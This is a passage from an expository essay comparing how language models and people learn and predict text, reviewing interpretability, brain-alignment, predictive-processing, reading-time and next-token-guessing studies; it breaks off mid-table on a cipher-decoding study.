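None of these studies traced people doing the same sums, so the contrast is with the schoolbook method, not with what people's brains do. Many people would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and most have memorised the sums of single digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of its results may be artifacts of the tools. Still, the model estimates the total and finds the last digit in parallel, while a person carrying a 1 adds the ones before the tens.

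Other results from the same Anthropic project look more human. When the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active before it began the next line, and it wrote towards one of them. Many human poets also choose the rhyme first. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

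The model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first activating Texas and then Austin. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A person could easily reason in the same two steps. Kulveit had argued that limits on data, computing power and design could push models towards human methods in some cases and away from them in others. These results fit that view better than a general claim that models do or don't think like us.

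### Comparing models with brains

Neuroscientists compare language models with the human brain. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. The researchers run a language model on the same text and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal states. They test the formula on text they didn't use to fit it. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is often called the brain score, and a high score suggests that the model and the brain represent some of the same information.

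Scores for the similarity between models and brain activity are often well above chance. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models significantly predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages studied. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) extends the comparison to creative thinking, using a different measure of similarity because each participant responded to too few items for the usual formula. It also uses the best-matching layer's score as the model's overall score. This common practice is a sensible way to test whether any stage of the model's processing resembles the brain, but picking the best of many layers makes high scores easier to obtain.

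The scores are a much less certain guide to process. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out that method. They argue that similar representations belong to the level of what a system computes, since two systems can share them and still use different methods to get from one to the next. As evidence, they cite work in which networks of very different designs all produced internal states that correlate with brain activity, with no clear agreement on which design does so best. If the scores measured a shared method, the scores of these networks ought to differ more.

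*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* reaches a similar conclusion. If models resemble brains because both predict the next word, surprisal should account for which layers best match the brain. It did not, and neither did a measure of how far each layer compresses information. The paper suggests instead that the alignment scores mainly reflect stable correspondences in the meanings of words. For example, a brain and a model could both represent "doctor" and "nurse" as related but use that information in quite different ways.

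Other researchers doubt that the scores show even this much. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examined one case of aligning a model to the brain and found that targets with the correspondence destroyed still produced 83 to 92% of the alignment score. If the original score were 0.50, those targets would score about 0.42 to 0.46, so at most about 0.08 could depend on a real correspondence.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reanalysed three sets of brain recordings with much stricter tests. One control shifted the model's internal states in time, so that they no longer lined up with the words people were hearing. Another replaced them with random numbers of the same dimensions. If such controls predict brain activity as well as the real states do, the prediction score can't be due to the model's processing of those particular words. The real states beat a simple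 baseline that accounted for nuisance factors in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none did they beat both that baseline and the best of the stricter controls.

Jia also checked whether the test could detect known similarities. It succeeded with an artificial signal and with repeated recordings of brain activity in one dataset. In another dataset, one person's brain activity did not match another's on the same measure, so the test can miss similarities we would expect. The correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. The reanalysis rarely reproduced the effect that other studies report, which weakens its negative result as evidence against them. Jia does not claim that language models can never align with brains.

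A different approach is to make a model less like the brain and see what abilities it loses. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) did this with BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words. On brain recordings from people reading *Harry Potter*, the altered model matched brain activity significantly less well in six participants, but it was not significantly worse at language modelling than a comparison model. The study may have missed small differences. Even so, the model apparently predicted words about as well with less resemblance to the brain, as Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect.

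Tosato and colleagues recommend intervening in both brains and models. Neuroscientists have long learned about language from brain injuries and electrical stimulation, and researchers can similarly disable or activate parts of a model. If comparable changes had comparable effects on both, that would be much better evidence that they use the same method than a correlation between their states would be. Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was half of such an experiment, and the other half would require a comparable intervention in a poet's brain.

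## How human learning differs from next-token prediction

Yudkowsky treats predicting text as quite unlike anything that shapes a human mind. The contrast is less sharp if brains also learn by prediction, as the neuroscience theory of predictive processing holds. In that case, people and language models may differ less in how they learn than in what they learn from and how they can act on it.

### Brains as predictors

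According to predictive processing, also known as predictive coding, the brain keeps an internal model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the next input from the senses. It compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. For example, if someone picks up an empty milk carton that she thinks is full, her hand flies up, and she expects less weight the next time. Pretraining follows the same steps, except that the language model predicts tokens instead of sensory input.

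Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, uses this theory to answer people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. He thinks they confuse several levels of explanation, each of which has a human counterpart:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learner | Evolution, selecting for reproduction | A company, seeking profit |
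| How it learns | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Knowledge of the world and ways of thinking | Knowledge of the world and ways of solving problems |
| How the network does this | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers in internal states |

Alexander argues that prediction shaped a language model's methods, but that the methods themselves need not involve looking up which token usually follows which. The same distinction applies to people. Evolution favoured brains that helped people reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, a child may have learned to add partly because addition helped her predict what the teacher would say after "three plus three is", but she isn't guessing anyone's next word when she adds.

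Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the expected length of the line by rotating such curves. The closest human parallel Alexander found is in the cells that help us keep track of where we are. One research team describes the activity of these cells using doughnut shapes in many dimensions, which people aren't aware of as they move around.

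This argument is a good answer to people who conclude from the training objective that a model can't reason. It is much weaker evidence that models resemble people. Alexander expects some differences in their methods, possibly important ones, because people and models learned to predict different things. Evolution shaped humans, octopuses and oak trees by selecting for reproduction, so the same objective can produce very different results.

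Predictive processing is also a very broad theory. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies a version of it called active inference to language models, and notes that in principle active inference covers a wide range of natural and artificial systems. Because the theory covers so many kinds of system, the fact that it fits both brains and language models is weaker evidence that the two are similar.

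### What each learner has to learn from

Models learn from far more language than people do. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by age 12. They report that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. Developers usually count tokens instead of words. If the 15 trillion are tokens, and a token averages three-quarters of an English word, the ratio falls to about 110,000.

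A child who hears a hundred million words in 12 years hears about 23,000 a day. At that rate, she would need 1.8 million years to hear 15 trillion words. By her third birthday she would have heard at most 25 million, yet most children of that age already speak in sentences.

Counting only words exaggerates the child's disadvantage, because people also learn through their other senses. A child who hears "Where are your shoes?" can see the hall, feel the cold floor and notice that her father is holding his coat. A network trained only on text has to work out what shoes are from what people write about them. Its training text also contains far more reference material, such as Wikipedia, than any child hears at home.

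People and models also differ in what they retain. Oh and Linzen report that a model can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times, and that researchers have extracted long passages from models word for word. People forget most of what they read. But models can also lose knowledge in a way that people rarely do. Tosato and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task damages what it learned before. A person who learns Spanish at 40 doesn't usually forget how to do long division. The brain learns gradually over a whole life, and it has critical periods in childhood when it is especially receptive to certain kinds of experience.

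A child's experience also comes from one body in one place at a time, and each moment follows from the last. Kulveit and colleagues compare pretraining to learning about the world only by overhearing conversations. Every few minutes the conversation switches to different people in a different year, in no particular order. If we overheard that a woman drew her sword and cried "Heretics must die!", the speaker might be describing the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or a video game, and we would need to keep all of these in mind to predict the next sentence. Someone who heard the same words at home would usually know that they came from the television.

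Kulveit and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to learning from contextless text. In their theory, human perception is a kind of hallucination that the senses constantly correct. A system trained on text without context has no fixed time and place on which to base its predictions, so imaginary worlds would seem as real to it as current events. They suggest that presenting training documents in a more orderly way might help, though they did not test this. Their explanation adds to Kalai and colleagues' statistical one, which would apply even to a model that always correctly identified the kind of document it was processing.

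### Acting and seeing what happens

According to the theory of active inference, the brain can reduce a prediction error either by changing its model or by changing the world. Someone who expects to see the kitchen table but finds the room dark can revise the expectation or switch on the light. During pretraining, a language model can respond to a wrong prediction only by changing its parameters, because the text it is predicting has already been written.

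Language models affect the world once people use them. Kulveit and colleagues note that people put a model's text on web pages, carry out plans it wrote, feed its output into other software and pick up ideas from it. They therefore regard a model's outputs as actions, and reject the common view that models are passive. They think the models of 2023 lacked a way to learn from the effects of those actions. A new model was trained only about once a year, and mostly on text that earlier models had not influenced.

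A thought experiment in the same paper shows what a learner misses without this feedback. In it, your only sensory input is dozens of security cameras, and you have to find yourself in the pictures. Knowing your hair colour would help, but waving your hand would be much more effective, because you could look for the person who waves. Babies can learn this way from the start, by kicking a toy and seeing it move.

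A chatbot gets some feedback from the user's replies and can adjust its next answer, but this normally leaves its parameters unchanged, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Tosato and colleagues similarly argue that attaching a model to a robot or giving it tools does not make it an active learner if its parameters stay fixed. It would be one only if its actions determined what data it trains on, as a child's actions do when she takes a clock apart to see what is inside.

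Even within one conversation, a model doesn't reliably separate its own contribution from everyone else's. Its output becomes part of its input, which causes the self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that something outside them is causing their movements.

Models can learn from the effects of their outputs more or less directly. The feedback is loosest when text from one model reaches the web and enters the training data of the next. It is tighter when a company collects conversations with users and fine-tunes later versions on them, and tightest when a model updates continuously from its own outputs and people's responses. Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter feedback to make models more self-aware and more likely to change the world to better match their predictions,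 even if no one sets out to build an agent.

That second expectation is speculative. The paper reports no experiment on it, and pretraining still scores a model only on how well it predicts its training text, regardless of how that text was produced. A weaker effect is more plausible. If a model usually explains fractions in one way and thousands of teachers copy that explanation, it will spread across the web, and the next model will learn it from there.

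The lack of feedback matters especially for conversation, because people usually speak to get something done. A toddler who says "juice" and gets water can point, shout or try another word, and over time she learns what works with each person. In pretraining, the score for predicting "juice" depends on whether that word came next in the transcript, not on whether the speaker got juice. The transcript may record what happened next, so the model can learn that such requests often succeed, but it learns this from other people's requests rather than by making its own.

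Tosato and colleagues argue that the brain's language system is geared towards communication and has dedicated mechanisms for working out what other people mean. They suggest training models on conversations and rewarding the models when communication succeeds. Companies now do something similar after pretraining by rewarding models for replies that people prefer.

Researchers dispute how much this difference matters. Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" and denied that their text reflects any communicative intent or any model of the reader's state of mind. Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors argue that living things learn through purposeful interaction with their surroundings, and that this gives them a core understanding and a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues, who cite both groups, reply that the contrast between living things and language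 models is less fundamental than it looks and may mostly disappear as feedback becomes tighter.

A person explaining a card game stops when her friend looks ready to play, whereas a base model, which has only been pretrained, continues a written explanation until the point where such explanations usually stop. That may be long after a reader has understood.

### From hearing a sentence to saying it

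Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future brain-like AI, describes a more basic difference in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks people overlook how strange pretraining is compared with such AI. When the next letter in a training document is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in the same context. This turns an observation of what somebody else wrote directly into behaviour, which Byrnes calls a magical transmutation.

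Byrnes argues that nothing similar happens in people. When you listen to a friend, your brain predicts sounds, but when you speak, it sends commands to your mouth and larynx. There is no simple way to convert a prediction of the sound "hello" into a command to say it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence, he goes further and says that this direct kind of imitative learning, which he calls "true" imitative learning, is impossible in humans and animals.

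Byrnes says people copy each other because they want to, consciously or not. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. In another of his examples, you see a man queue for ice cream and learn that the queue leads to ice cream, but you join it only if you already want some or want to be like him. A base model needs no such motive to continue text as its writer would.

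A language model's sampling program turns a prediction of someone else's next word into the system's own next word. People have nothing that automatically speaks their predictions, which is why the linguist from the opening section can predict "eated" and still say "ate". A base model therefore has a more direct route than any person from knowing how people talk to talking like them, so this difference from human learning is a reason to expect human-like output.

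Byrnes adds the caveats that much of the training data is fiction or raw data, not a record of how people behave, and that a model may respond to unfamiliar prompts in ways no person would. Later training also changes what a model does, though he thinks it mostly selects among patterns learned in pretraining. He illustrates this with invented numbers, in which pretraining raises a model's chance of producing a difficult proof from 1 in 10⁵⁰ to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 10⁴⁷, and all later training raises it to 30%, a factor of 300. Byrnes says the balance could shift as companies do more reinforcement learning.

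One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2*, drawing on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, objected that people may absorb a lot from their culture without reward. The commenter gave the example of babies learning that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks appear to know this without having met another animal. He added that learning a fact about objects is different from adopting someone's behaviour. The commenter then largely conceded that people's motives come from elsewhere and that they learn differently from language models.

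Active inference is a better reply, although Kulveit and colleagues did not present it as one. In that theory, a single objective governs both perception and action, since the brain can make a prediction come true by acting on it. If your brain predicts the feeling of your own mouth saying "hello", it might make the prediction come true by moving your mouth. Prediction and behaviour would then be much more closely connected in people than Byrnes suggests.

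This reply weakens his claim about separate machinery, but it doesn't show that people work like base models. While listening, you predict your friend's voice, but the prediction that leads to speech would have to be about your own. We often know exactly how somebody will finish a sentence and feel no urge to say it.

Byrnes's claim is also much more convincing for single sentences than for whole languages. A child who grows up in Glasgow picks up a Glasgow accent without deciding to copy each vowel. Byrnes can say that she unconsciously wants to sound like the people around her, but if unconscious and indirect motives count, it's hard to find a case of imitation that would contradict him. Still, hearing a sentence isn't enough to make a person say it, whereas a base model will produce a sentence if it is trained on enough similar ones.

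In the discussion under the 2026 essay, Byrnes applies the same contrast to learning. Suppose a model trains on the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He expects the model to learn category theory, along with typical beginner misunderstandings. He does not expect it to learn the students' ability to change how they think over a month until a strange subject makes sense, or to use that ability to invent a field that nobody has written about.

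Byrnes imagines people from a century before linear algebra, each of whom gets one hour to read a shared set of notes and add to them. He thinks they would never develop the subject, however good the notes, because getting used to its many connected ideas takes longer than an hour. He was replying to a commenter who suggested that clever adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything if they kept good enough notes. A model with fixed parameters is in a similar position to these people, since everything new it works out has to stay in the text in front of it.

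This argument rests on intuition, and it may understate what models can do with long texts. A model can also read its notes far faster than a person can. But the argument is right that what people learn one day changes how they think the next, and that a pretrained model lacks this kind of learning.

### Learning by prediction and by correction

People can learn a new language both by predicting what comes next and by having their mistakes corrected. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by teaching the same artificial language to people and to small GPT-style models.

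The 102 participants were adult native Mandarin speakers in southern China. Over seven days, they learned Brocanto2, a language of 13 words, such as "pleck" and "klin", for describing the pieces and moves in a board game. Nobody told them the grammar. They heard a phrase or sentence while looking at the piece or move it described, judged whether it was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross. They made 288 judgements a day, and half of the items contained an error. The researchers scanned the participants' brains on the first day. On the last day, the participants judged 144 new items without feedback.

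The models shared a two-layer design with about 15 million parameters. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from the correct answers to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third did both. A fourth also judged sentences but learned from rewards, through reinforcement learning. All of them learned their tasks well:

| Model | Performance | Match with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
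| Prediction | 91% of the sentences it wrote were new and grammatical | The strongest and most widespread |
| Feedback | 100% of judgements correct | Mainly in language areas and the default mode network, but varied between training runs |
| Both | 96% of sentences, 97% of judgements | Little beyond what the other two explained |
| Reward | About 96% of judgements correct | None that was statistically significant |

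To measure the match between a model and a brain, the researchers took pairs of sentences and calculated how much the model's representations of the two sentences differed, and how much the brain activity they produced differed. A model and a brain match if the same pairs are similar or different in both. The analysis controlled for the length of the sentences, when they occurred in the session and any similarity that an untrained model would show.

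The prediction model matched the participants' brain activity best, even though they were learning from corrections. It did significantly better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks. When the researchers trained it ten times from different random starting points, the maps of where it matched the brain were very similar, with an average correlation of about 0.86, compared with about 0.12 for the feedback model. As training continued, changes in the prediction model corresponded less to areas that process sights and sounds and more to areas involved in language.

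This supports Alexander's view that prediction is an important part of how people learn. It also shows again that success at a task is a poor guide to how humanlike a model is. The feedback model judged every sentence correctly and the reward model did almost as well, while people averaged only 79%. Yet the reward model had no detectable resemblance to people's brain activity.

Prediction may not explain the difference, because, as Yang and colleagues caution, the models' training inputs differed along with their objectives. The prediction model saw only grammatical sentences, while the feedback model also needed ungrammatical ones to learn to tell the two apart. The researchers trained another prediction model on twice as many sentences, the same number the feedback model saw, and it matched the brain just as well. The amount of data is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the kind of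 data may still matter, since these sentences were also all grammatical.

The models also passed through their data up to 200 times, received no pictures, and started with no language, whereas the participants already knew Mandarin and some English. As in other brain comparisons, different methods could also produce similar representations. Yang and colleagues do not claim that prediction is necessary or sufficient for human learning, and they note that some researchers think it is a by-product of learning a language rather than the cause.

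The feedback model was more informative than the prediction model about which people would learn well. To predict each participant's score on the final test, the researchers built a separate model from the language itself and that person's early answers. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.27. It rose to 0.43 when they added the aspects of first-day brain activity that the feedback model captured, but did not improve significantly when they added those that the prediction model captured.

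The advantage of feedback over prediction was only just significant (p = 0.047), and most of the variation between people remained unexplained. Still, the result suggests that how people learn in general may differ from what makes some of them learn better than others. Perhaps everyone picks up the patterns of a language by anticipating them, but people vary more in how well they use corrections. A model trained only on prediction could then resemble the average learner without accounting for why some students do better than others.

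### Giving a model a child's share of words

The Brocanto2 experiment varied the objective, whereas the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, lets researchers vary the amount of data. It provides collections of at most 100 million words, about the most a child will have experienced by the age of 12. According to Oh and Linzen, around 40% of this material is speech or text intended for children. If a next-token model needed trillions of words to learn grammar, models trained on these collections would fail to learn it.

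Oh and Linzen report that BabyLM models learn robust generalisations about language from far less text than commercial models use. So a model can learn much of how a language works without that vast quantity of data. Commercial models probably use a lot of the data to learn other facts, such as which company makes the B58 engine.

Training on less data may also make models more like people. A model trained on less text has less chance to memorise facts that most readers don't know, and it predicts human reading times better. Some of the difference between people and commercial models therefore seems to come from the amount of training data, and using less would reduce it without changing the training objective. Oh and Linzen suggest that less training might also keep models from developing their unusually good memory for earlier parts of a text, which emerges only after a lot of training.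 It is not yet known whether BabyLM's collection is small enough to prevent either kind of superhuman memory.

A hundred million words is still a lot, since a talkative 12-year-old might have heard that many, and children master most of the grammar years earlier. Even with this smaller collection, a next-token model trained only on its text learns from many people's words without seeing what they were talking about or getting a reply from any of them.

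## Word prediction and mistakes compared with people's

According to premise 2, whatever encodes human-level knowledge behaves like a human. If so, models should resemble people more closely as they learn more of what people know. Reading provides a precise test, because readers and language models both anticipate the next word. Researchers compare how improbable each word in a text is according to a model with how long people take to read that word. For years, models that predicted the next word better also matched people's reading times better, but then the trend reversed.

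### How surprisal becomes a reading time

People usually read a predictable word faster than an unpredictable one. After "I purchased a", for example, "banana" should take less time to read than "cassowary". Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. Surprisal rises by 1 bit each time the word's probability halves, so a word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

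Researchers measure difficulty by timing readers. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking studies, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word.

Long words and rare words also take longer to read, and trouble with one word often slows down the next. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) uses the usual method to isolate the effect of surprisal. The researchers fit one formula that predicts reading times from each word's length, frequency and position, along with facts about the previous word, and a second that adds the language model's surprisal. They then test both on reading times not used in the fitting. The more probable the second formula makes those times, compared with the first, the better the language model fits human readers.

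The formula also estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. If one model's surprisal were half of another's on every word, the two would fit equally well, because the formula would double the milliseconds per bit. The fit gets worse only when the pattern of surprisal across words changes, for example when a model becomes far better than readers at predicting some words but not others.

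### Better predictions and a worse fit

Oh and Linzen compared many models of different sizes and amounts of training text on two collections of reading times, Natural Stories (self-paced reading of articles and short stories) and the Dundee Corpus (eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials). In both, as the models got better at predicting the next word, their word probabilities predicted reading times better at first and then worse. An earlier study by Oh and William Schuler found the best fit after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what commercial models use.

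*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that having seen the test texts in training is not why models predict them too well. Larger models predict reading times less well, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same for brain scans. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the models that best predicted reading times behaved like n-gram models, an old and simple type that predicts each word from the few before it.

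This is consistent with the argument that a perfect predictor of human text would write as people do, because that argument is about matching what people write, whereas reading times depend on what a reader expects. The author of a detective story knows who the murderer is before the reader does. A model that could predict the name on the last page would be closer to a perfect predictor of detective stories, but less like someone reading one for the first time. Premise 2 doesn't allow for the possibility that, as a model learns more, its writing becomes more human-like while its predictions become less like a human reader's.

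### Remembering what readers forget or never knew

Oh and Linzen trace the mismatch to two kinds of memory. The first is the model's long-term memory of its training text. Their example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." A reader who doesn't know this might give "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprisal, while a large model might give it 90%, or about 0.15 bits. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds of reading time, the reader will spend about 20 milliseconds longer on the word than the model's surprisal implies. A smaller model that has never learned the fact would give the word a probability closer to the reader's.

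Proper names show this pattern. Oh and Linzen report that names are much more predictable to models than to readers, and that the gap is wider for larger models. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes similar findings for rare words in general. It also notes that larger models overestimate the time people spend on function words such as "the" and "of". Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single rate for converting bits of surprisal into milliseconds of reading time can correct both.

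Experiments with specialist readers support the same explanation. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks made it better at predicting the reading times of people who knew those subjects, but too much of this training made its predictions worse. A model seems to predict reading times best when it knows about as much as the reader.

Readers who don't know where Elvis was born still expect the name of a city, which makes any plausible city a little easier to read. Oh and Linzen think language models spread probability across plausible cities less than readers do, because training rewards the models only for the word that actually came next. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly and has improved the fit to human data.

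The other kind of memory is for the text the model is processing. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, can refer back to any earlier word in its context, which may be many thousands of words long. If a recipe mentions onions twice, several pages apart, the model can use the first mention to predict the second as easily as if it were in the previous sentence. People reading a long novel forget the names of minor characters, which the model can still refer back to.

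The clearest evidence comes from texts that repeat a passage. When the passage appeared again, models gave its words probabilities close to 1. People predicted the repeated words much less accurately, and their reading did not speed up as much as it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

Models are also less likely than people to confuse nouns within a sentence. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is singular and close to the verb. Transformers make this kind of error much less often.

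If memory causes the mismatch, weakening a model's memory should reduce it. Several studies have found that it does, whether they gave the model only a few recent words or made it rely less on earlier ones. However, one study found that fading memory helped a model learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times. Oh and Linzen themselves call the existing evidence "observational and preliminary", because most of it comes from ordinary texts that weren't designed to test memory. They propose timing people as they read factual sentences, then asking them whether they already knew the facts. If the explanation is right, a model that knows the facts should match readers who already knew them more closely than it matches readers who didn't.

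### Sentences that lead readers astray

Linguists call "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef" a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers towards the wrong structure. Most readers first think the girl fed a lamb, then realize at "was" that someone served her lamb. Starting with "The girl who was fed the lamb" avoids the problem.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) used reading times from 2,000 people on sentences like these. In this type of sentence, people took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read the three words starting at "was" in the ambiguous version. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had about 4 bits more surprisal at those words. On ordinary sentences, each bit of GPT-2's surprisal corresponded to about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so the predicted delay was only about 8 milliseconds.

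Oh and Linzen suggest that these sentences are easy for models because models can keep several possible structures in memory at once. If one of those structures already has the girl as the one who eats, "was" is less surprising. To test this, Timkey and colleagues used models that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, and lowered the limit on how many structures each model could keep at once from 1,000 down to 1.

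Limiting the models to a few structures increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small. It was too small even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct reading, which should have made "was" ungrammatical. The limit also made the models worse at predicting reading times for ordinary sentences, so it can't be a general way to make them more like human readers.

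Probably no adjustment to the probabilities would be enough to explain the delay. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay requires 150 extra bits of surprisal, which would make the three words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable. No reasonable predictor would assign a slightly awkward sentence a probability that low.

A better explanation is that people do something extra when they have misread a sentence's structure, such as going back and working it out again. In an earlier eye-tracking study led by Timkey, surprisal accounted for the delay when readers kept reading, but it greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. A base model computes its next prediction in the same number of steps whether or not the sentence has just turned out to have an unexpected structure.

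Knowing too much can't be the whole reason that models differ from human readers. GPT-2 knows far less than current models and is one of the better predictors of reading times on ordinary text, yet it fails to predict nearly all of the extra slowdown that garden-path sentences cause in readers.

### Similar numbers from different computations

Even a very good fit would not show that a model anticipates words the way people do. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the practice of searching for the best-fitting model in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with about 52,000 completions people gave for 3,085 sentences. For example, people completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", "swarm", "bee" or "nest".

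The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. To see how each model arrived at them, the researchers converted its internal states at earlier layers into words, as if the computation had stopped there. In one example, the top predictions at GPT-2's first layer included common words such as "the" and "a", whereas an early layer of Pythia produced mostly strings of brackets and punctuation. Pythia's probabilities changed gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end.

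Some of this contrast may matter less than it seems, because GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to turn words into internal states and back, while Pythia uses separate tables. Reading Pythia's early layers as words may therefore produce nonsense even if they contain useful information. Still, if we can't infer from the probabilities that GPT-2 works like Pythia, we can't infer from them that either one works like a person.

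Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also criticise Oh and Linzen's proposal to give models weaker memories. They argue that if researchers keep adjusting a model until it matches people, the match no longer explains anything. They would rather ask which limits on human thinking make worse probability estimates predict reading times better. This is a fair warning against treating a good fit as the goal. But weakening one kind of memory and checking whether the fit improves does test a particular cause, and Oh and Linzen's evidence includes several such tests.

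In May 2025, the maintainers of Natural Stories announced that the original reading times were misaligned by one word. Researchers had been matching each word's surprisal to the time people spent on a neighbouring word, yet many had still found a good fit. This may be partly because difficulty with one word often affects the next, but the mistake shows how little we can learn from a correlation about what readers are doing. The rise and fall that Oh and Linzen describe also appears in the Dundee Corpus, so it doesn't depend on Natural Stories alone.

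The objection is about how models and readers make their predictions, so it doesn't affect premise 2, which is about behaviour. For that premise, it is enough that models' predictions stopped becoming more like readers' as the models improved.

### People try the model's task

Reading times show people's expectations only indirectly. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to predict the next token, as language models do. On a website, 60 participants went through passages of internet text one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

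The participants guessed correctly 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a leading model when it came out in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by today's standards, was more accurate than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%.

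The task was unfair to people in one way, because they don't normally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether it narrowed because people found word fragments confusing or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

The loss used to train models also depends on the whole set of probabilities they assign, not just their single best guess. In a second experiment, 54 people saw pairs of tokens, one from the original text and one from a small model, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than GPT-2 here too. But they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at expressing confidence as a percentage. The first experiment is better evidence that models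 surpass people at word prediction.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that models may predict words better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a model can predict the next token well and still plan poorly. The knowledge advantage would be a problem for a study of purely linguistic skill, but it belongs in an assessment of premise 2, because extra knowledge would be one reason models' predictions differ from people's.

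The participants also wrote much better than GPT-2, although they were worse at guessing what came next. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including details that don't affect coherence. People can therefore write well without being excellent predictors of other people's text, whereas a base model can write only by predicting what comes next.

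### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

If models rely on probability even where people would follow a rule, they should make different mistakes from people. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted where those mistakes would occur based on models' training in next-word prediction ("autoregression"). They expected a model's accuracy on a task to depend on how common the task is in internet text and on how probable the input and the correct output are, even when there is only one right answer.

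The main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People on puzzle forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. To decode a message, you move every letter back 13 places, whether or not the message makes sense.

The reason it might matter to a model comes from Bayes' rule:

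P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second couldn't change the result. If its decoding is a little unreliable, the second term can make a wrong answer more probable than the right one. In one of the study's coded sentences, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered "changed". If the letters seemed to fit "chanted" ten times better, but "changed" was a hundred times more likely in that sentence, "changed" would be ten times more probable overall.

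The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy when more probable or common | Accuracy when less so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
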